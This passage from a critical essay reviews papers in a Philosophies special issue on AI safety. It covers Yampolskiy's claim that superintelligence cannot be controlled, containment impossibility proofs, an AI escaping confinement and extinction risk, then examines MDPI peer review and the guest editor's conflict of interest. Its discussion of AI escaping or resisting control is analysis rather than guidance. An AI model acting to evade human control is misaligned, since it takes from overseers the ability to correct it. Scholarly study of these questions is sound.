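Their record includes a case in which a fraudster cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000. It also includes harm that arises just because people know deepfakes exist. In Gabon, the belief that a genuine video of the president was a deepfake contributed to a failed coup.

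The proposed observatory would then study how each event could have gone worse, a method that Aliman and colleagues adapt from research on disasters such as earthquakes. For each incident, they try to think of a plausible version in which somebody dies, and they drop the incident if they can't do so within a set time limit. For example, some medical AI performed badly after COVID-19 arrived because nothing in its training data resembled the new disease. With a more aggressive disease and greater reliance on AI, the same weakness could have killed many people. Aliman and colleagues therefore recommend releasing AI in stages, as with vaccines, and keeping a human team ready to take over.

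Imagining how a near miss could have been worse is a good way to learn from it, but the results depend on who does the imagining. Aliman and colleagues keep eight of the fifteen groups of incidents in the record after applying this test. They drop the group on algorithmic bias, which includes inaccurate medical diagnoses, even though it is easy to imagine a wrong diagnosis killing a patient. They leave bias to the many existing guidelines on AI ethics, which is a fair division of labour but doesn't show that bias cannot be lethal.

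### Artificial stupidity or eternal creativity

For the long term, Aliman and colleagues compare two approaches without choosing one. One approach, "artificial stupidity", is to deliberately hold an AI to human levels of performance by limiting its memory and speed, or even by giving it human biases. Its supporters observe that AI tends to go quickly from human to superhuman performance on a task, and they fear that people could not control the result. But many minds of ordinary ability can together outdo any one of them. Bostrom calls an extreme case a collective superintelligence. A company that ran enough copies of a human-level AI might produce one, so the limits would have to apply to the number of copies too.

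"Eternal creativity" comes from earlier work by Aliman and draws on the physicist David Deutsch. It distinguishes systems by whether they can consciously create and understand explanations, which only people can do at present. On this view, people can control an AI that lacks this ability, but it will never understand human morality well enough to share all our values. An AI with the ability might come to share them, but nobody could control it, and it would deserve the same rights as a person. We therefore cannot have both control and full alignment, and safety means correcting errors forever.

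Because of the word "consciously", a machine that made scientific discoveries without being conscious would count as controllable, however capable it was. But lacking consciousness does not make a machine easier to stop.

### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

Yampolskiy himself argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He invited papers on the control problem to *Philosophies* but published his main argument elsewhere. He posted *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as a preprint and published an 84-page article on the same subject in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility* (Yampolskiy, 2022).

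He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when it is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for them. With each step, the car becomes more helpful and the passenger decides less. *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the argument in Daily Philosophy, concludes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both".

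Yampolskiy also offers a paradox in which someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey. Obeying that order means disobeying it, and vice versa. This proves that no machine can carry out every order that can be put into words, but soldiers have the same limit and armies still function. The paradox is not evidence that a machine would refuse an ordinary order to shut down.

The more substantial part of the case is that control requires people to predict, understand and verify what an AI will do, and that each of these has limits. For example, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no single algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it would harm people. Suppose such an algorithm existed, and we added to any harmless program an instruction to do harm once it had finished. The new program would be dangerous only if the original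 eventually finished, so the algorithm could tell us whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem covers arbitrary programs, as Yampolskiy acknowledges. Engineers can instead try to build a program they can check, and refuse to run any they can't. Perhaps no superintelligence could be simple enough to check, but the theorem does not establish this.

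The main objection is that Yampolskiy's standard requires complete certainty that a superintelligence will never cause a disaster. Haider defends a similar conclusion in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* and likewise defines complete control as "full predictability of AI actions and total adherence to safety requirements". Nobody has that kind of control over an airliner or a hospital, so we can't infer from its absence how likely a disaster is.

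Yampolskiy can reply that people learn from a plane crash, whereas the first failure of a superintelligence may be the last. Small risks also add up. A 1% chance of disaster every year means about a 63% chance of at least one in a century. But if people halved the risk each year, starting from 1%, the total would never reach 2%. The long-term risk therefore depends heavily on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows, which an impossibility proof cannot determine.

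By September 2026 Yampolskiy wanted a permanent ban. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification that a pause would not be enough and that people should build only narrow systems, such as ones for curing particular diseases. He regarded the Hugging Face break-in as confirming his 2012 warning that AI would escape confinement. He said that "not doing things is very easy", but explained that stopping may not be easy for laboratories because each expects the others to continue. He therefore thinks the United States and China would have to put pressure on all of them at once.

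Even a moderate chance that superintelligence would kill everyone would justify a ban on building it, without proof that it is impossible to control. The host also mentioned that Yampolskiy had put the chance of extinction above 99%. The argument about control gives little support to that figure, because an uncontrollable machine might still do no harm.

### What animals want

People want to control AI so that it serves human interests. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche wants AI to serve animals' interests too. He divides the task into finding out what animals value ("extraction") and combining those values with each other and with human values ("aggregation").

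Animals can't answer questionnaires, so Ziesche turns to animal welfare science. Researchers can measure stress hormones, read pain in facial expressions, and track movement with implanted chips or satellites. He would give an AI the raw data rather than people's conclusions from it, because people who eat meat or want land have an interest in the answer. He even argues that AI would be a better custodian of animals than humans are.

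Aggregation is harder because many people want to eat animals, and predators need to. An animal may also want things that are bad for it, such as to scratch a wound. Ziesche would let the AI overrule the animal's immediate wish in favour of what it would want if it were better informed. For predation, he considers technology that would remove all suffering from nature. He recognises that an AI might end animal suffering by painlessly killing all animals, so he suggests giving weight to their interest in staying alive.

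No amount of data can determine how much weight each interest should have. Sensors might show that a pig suffers on a farm and that a farmer would lose income without it, but not how to weigh the suffering against the income. Ziesche suggests an AI that respects both human and animal rights, and says this would resemble the status quo. But the status quo includes factory farming, which he condemns. An AI that gave pigs' interests the same weight as similar human interests would have to oppose what billions of people eat, while one that deferred to those people would change little for the pigs. Ziesche admits that he leaves unsolved the problem of aggregation, which is the part that matters most for animals.

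### Suffering without consciousness

In *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering*, Steven Umbrello and Stefan Sorgner argue that a robot might suffer even if it were not conscious. *Philosophies* published the paper in May 2019, in an earlier special issue about AI with bodies.

Umbrello and Sorgner start from the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, who holds that much human thinking takes place outside consciousness. The brain filters and interprets information before any of it reaches awareness. A machine with sensors that learns by acting in the world could do something similar without any awareness. They then argue that suffering does not require physical pain. A humiliated person suffers from realising that others do not value them as they value themselves. Since this realisation is a kind of cognition, and cognition can occur without consciousness, perhaps suffering can too.

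The last step does not follow. Some cognition is unconscious, but humiliation as we know it is something a person feels, and it is hard to see what would be bad about it if nobody felt anything. The argument may also apply too widely, because if unconscious processing were enough for suffering, the filters in a contented person's brain might be suffering without that person's knowledge.

Umbrello and Sorgner's other example is the fetus, which may feel pain before its brain has fully developed. But a fetus that feels pain is to that extent conscious. They also report that fetuses without a brain show the same reactions, which suggests that the reactions are reflexes. They call their thesis "wholly speculative" and concede that they have no full account of suffering outside consciousness.

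## How far the journal's peer review can be trusted

Umbrello and Sorgner's argument fails at its last step, and Williams and Yampolskiy gave Tay a score that doesn't fit their own definition. Referees approved both papers. All journals publish some weak arguments, so this proves little by itself, but researchers in Finland and elsewhere also doubt that MDPI's journals check papers carefully enough. MDPI has about 500 journals, so these researchers could be right about the publisher in general and wrong about *Philosophies*. Even if the journal's referees are usually poor, it could have found good ones for its papers on AI.

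### The case against MDPI

MDPI earns its fee only when an editor accepts a paper. A rejection takes staff time and brings in nothing, so MDPI has a financial reason to accept a lot of papers and to decide quickly, since authors like a quick answer. Special issues bring in more papers because each guest editor invites colleagues to submit. A publisher with these incentives can still insist on careful refereeing, but it loses money in the short run by doing so.

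Finland has acted on this concern through its Publication Forum (JUFO), whose expert panels of nearly 300 researchers graded journals from level 0 to level 3 in 2024. Papers in level 0 journals count for less in Finnish universities' funding. JUFO's *Grey area journals to level 0* (2024) described "grey area" journals as ones that charge APCs and try to publish as much as possible while spending as little time as possible on editing and quality checks. Such journals are hard to grade because they can have the required expert board and peer-review procedure and still review papers unreliably. JUFO gave MDPI's *Sustainability* as an example of a journal whose problems may come from how its publisher works.

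Until September 2024, JUFO judged each journal separately. That month it allowed its panels to count a publisher's operating model against a journal. Times Higher Education suggested in *Finland downgrades MDPI and Frontiers* that the change might be controversial. JUFO's steering group then lowered 271 journals to level 0 from January 2025, according to its *Changes to the classification* (2024). The blogger deevybee (2024), in *Finland vs. Germany*, counted 187 from MDPI and 82 from Frontiers, another open-access publisher. Only 16 MDPI journals stayed at level 1, so about 92% of those previously at that level were downgraded.

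A journal was downgraded unless a panel asked for it to keep its place. A downgrade therefore shows that no panel was ready to recommend the journal without reservation, but not that anyone had read its referee reports and found them poor.

MDPI's *Statement on JUFO's Reclassification of MDPI Journals* (2025) argues that a downgrade of so many journals at once could not be a fair assessment of each. That is a reasonable complaint, and JUFO soon reversed some of the downgrades. JUFO's *Results of Spring 2025 panel evaluations* (2025) reports that the panels raised 33 journals and other outlets, including some from MDPI and Frontiers, from level 0 to level 1. Even if all 33 had been among the 271, they would make up only about an eighth of the total.

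The rest of MDPI's reply is weaker. MDPI responded as if the complaint were about APCs, which traditional publishers also charge, but JUFO had complained about APCs combined with hurried editing. JUFO had also promised to look at other publishers' fast-growing journals in spring 2025. MDPI pointed out that Web of Science covered 298 of its journals and Scopus 303, but this doesn't answer the worry that a journal can meet formal standards and still review badly. Journals can also lose their place in an index. MDPI reports in its *Annual Achievements Report 2024* that Web of Science had removed its *Journal of Personalized Medicine* because of doubts about the relevance of its content.

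MDPI and JUFO also disagree about growth. JUFO described a sharp increase in Finnish papers in MDPI and Frontiers journals, while MDPI cited a newsletter's analysis that the two publishers' share of Finnish open-access papers was fairly small and had recently fallen. Both could be right if the number of papers rose for years and the share then fell. MDPI's statement defending its editorial care also contains an unfilled citation template, a minor but embarrassing mistake.

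Settling the matter would require comparing referee reports, or the errors that referees missed, at MDPI and at other publishers, and neither side did this. JUFO relied on complaints from researchers and on its panels' judgement, and wrote only that quality checks "may not work reliably". The opinion of so many working researchers is a good reason to look closely at an MDPI journal before trusting it, but not a reason to dismiss everything the journal publishes.

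MDPI has kept growing despite the dispute, and its *Annual Report 2025* announced 12% more submissions and a total of 500 titles. JUFO has begun to examine individual journals' practices more closely. The minutes of its philosophy and theology panel, *Paneelikokous (20) 8.10.2025* (2025), separate grey-area journals from predatory ones and record a new requirement for level 1, that a journal's editing and reviewing be careful and reliable. To help panels apply it, JUFO drew up a list of 19 warning signs, the *Checklist of Problematic Practices in Scientific Journals' Editorial and Quality Assessment* (2025). It also replaced the name "level 0" with "other identified publication channels" in 2026. Judging journals individually is fairer to a good journal with a distrusted publisher, provided the panels can find out how the journal actually treats its papers.

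### The journal's own record

*Philosophies* uses double-blind review. According to its *Aims & Scope*, the editors use software to check submissions for plagiarism, and MDPI belongs to the Committee on Publication Ethics. But the plagiarism check and the membership are part of MDPI's general ethics statement, so they don't distinguish *Philosophies* from the journals that JUFO distrusts.

Double-blind review also has limits in a field where authors post their work online first. Any referee who searched for the title of Miller and colleagues' paper could have found their preprint, with their names on it.

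For papers it publishes, the journal's median time to a first decision is about 38 days. Many philosophy journals take months, but most of that time is waiting, and 38 days is long enough for a referee to read a paper properly. MDPI typically publishes a paper about a week after the editors accept it, but that week is production time and isn't evidence about the refereeing.

National rankings might provide an outside assessment of the journal. In Finland, JUFO took the list of downgraded journals out of its announcement in June 2026 and refers readers to its online portal for current levels. Its philosophy panel does not mention *Philosophies* in its minutes for October 2025 or spring 2026 (JUFO, *Paneelikokous (20) 15.4.2026*, 2026). At the April meeting, the panel considered lowering three other journals. It lowered the *European Journal for Philosophy of Religion*, which both Web of Science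 and Scopus had dropped. It kept a South African theology journal at level 1, although Web of Science had dropped it too, and postponed a decision on the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*, whose entire editorial board had resigned.

*Philosophies* may be missing from that list because the panel was content with it, or because it had already lost its level. Even a known downgrade would be hard to interpret, since a Finnish panel has been able to lower a journal's level because of its publisher since 2024.

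The Norwegian Directorate for Higher Education and Skills records that in February 2017 *Philosophies* met the criteria of ERIH PLUS, a European index of humanities and social science journals. It qualified by having an academic editorial board and peer review. Meeting these criteria is separate from the level a journal receives in Norway's own ranking, and it does not show how good the peer review is.

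Poland's official rating of the journal is clearer, and it is low. The science ministry there gives each journal a number of points, and the research portal MOST Wiedzy lists 20 for *Philosophies* in every year from 2019 to 2024. *Gender & Society* and *International Affairs* had 200 each in 2020, according to Adam Mickiewicz University's *nauki o kulturze i religii lista czasopism punktowanych 2020*, a list for scholars of culture and religion. The low score in 2019 is unsurprising because *Philosophies* was only three years old, but the score did not rise when Scopus began to cover the journal. Still, the points measure a journal's standing, and a little-known journal can have careful referees.

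MDPI quotes praise from authors in *Philosophies MDPI*. One calls the referees "detailed, considerate and rigorous", and another was grateful for "sharply worded" suggestions. Both had their papers accepted, and MDPI chose the quotations, so they show little more than that some authors were satisfied.

### The guest editor's own papers

Yampolskiy co-wrote three of the six papers in the issue he edited. This is a conflict of interest, because a guest editor normally helps decide which papers go into the issue and cannot judge his own work impartially. Double-blind review does not remove the conflict, because it hides the authors' names from the referees but not from the editor.

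The Directory of Open Access Journals, an index that sets standards for open-access publishing, recommends that guest editors' own papers make up no more than 25% of a special issue. By January 2026, MDPI said it monitored this limit and told guest editors about it in advance. Three of the six papers (50%) in Yampolskiy's special issue were his own, while the limit would have allowed only one.

MDPI notes that in a very small issue, such as one with three papers, a guest editor can exceed the limit with a single paper. That doesn't explain this case, because one paper out of six would have been within the limit. But MDPI may not have applied the limit in 2020 and 2021, and Yampolskiy, who had suggested twenty topics, may have expected many more submissions.

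The main question is who made the decisions on his papers. MDPI says that guest editors' submissions go through the same independent review as any others. Philosophies explains in *Special Issues* that the editor-in-chief or another board member oversees the appointment of guest editors and their proposals, which is not the same as deciding on each paper. The published review report on Miller and colleagues' paper does not name the editor who accepted it. Naming the responsible editor on each paper would remove most of the doubt.

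Papers by a guest editor's friends and collaborators raise a milder form of the same problem. Ziesche had written with Yampolskiy before, and so had Aliman and Kester by the time the issue closed. Few people worked on the safety of superintelligent machines in 2020, and most of them knew each other, so an issue on the subject could hardly avoid such ties. But these ties make it more important that at least one referee comes from outside this group.

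### From submission to acceptance

Miller and colleagues' paper took 56 days from submission to acceptance, including revisions. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* took 40 days, over Christmas and New Year, and *Facing Immersive "Post-Truth" in AIVR?* took 38. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* took only 14. Ziesche submitted it on 23 March 2021 and a revised version on 5 April, which the editors accepted the next day.

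Three of these four papers went through the whole process in about the time *Philosophies* now takes to reach a first decision, or less. They did so in 2020 and 2021, when the journal was smaller and may have been quicker. Even so, it is remarkable that referees read Ziesche's paper, wrote their comments and got a revised version back in under two weeks, a period that included Easter.

A fast review can be a good one, since a referee needs at most a day or two to read a paper of this length and write a careful report. When a referee takes five months, the paper has usually sat untouched for most of that time. But two weeks gives an editor little time to find another specialist if the first declines, and gives an author little time to rethink an argument. A demanding referee might have asked Ziesche for at least a tentative answer to the problem of aggregation. The referees may have done so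 and accepted that there was none, but the dates don't show whether they did.

The dates do not suggest that Yampolskiy's papers got through peer review more easily. The two he co-wrote took 56 and 40 days, and the other two took 38 and 14. With only four papers, the difference could easily be chance, and revision times may explain part of it.

### What three referees did with one paper

The review report on *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* is better evidence than any of these dates because it contains the referees' comments and the authors' replies. The three referees differed greatly in what they knew and how much they wrote.

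The first referee, who raised the objection from updateless decision theory, wrote more than a thousand words and clearly knew the literature on AI risk. The second approached the paper from machine learning and modestly asked the authors to say if the objection rested on a misunderstanding. The third had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but was "not particularly knowledgeable about this field in general". That referee wrote about a hundred words, called the paper publishable and asked only for an explanation of how an AGI could make itself immune to Pascal's mugging, as the paper asserted it could. In Pascal's mugging, someone extracts a concession by threatening an enormous harm that is very unlikely to happen.

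The authors took the comments seriously and made most of the changes the first referee wanted. They explained how an AGI could resist Pascal's mugging and moved that discussion into the section on blackmail. The first referee had also suggested putting "weak orthogonality thesis" in the title to avoid misunderstanding. The authors used "strong" instead, which is better because the strong thesis is the one they attack.

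But the authors set aside the most serious objection, which came from updateless decision theory. The first referee had expressed sympathy with the wish to avoid such a complex subject, and an editor could fairly read that as permission to leave it out. The published second round contains only the second referee's report, whose remaining complaints were about other matters, such as a vague definition of instrumental drives, so there is no sign that anyone pressed the authors further. Häggström's later footnote suggests that the first referee had found a real weakness, and a stricter editor would have asked for a paragraph on it.

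This was good refereeing on the whole, and many authors in better-known journals get less useful comments. The guest editor had co-written the paper, so *Philosophies* did not simply accept his work without scrutiny. But one paper can't show how often the journal does this well. Even if only one paper in three got a referee as thorough as the first, a paper picked at random would have a one-in-three chance of being one of them. If the editors had sent this paper only to referees like the third, the authors would only have had to explain Pascal's mugging.
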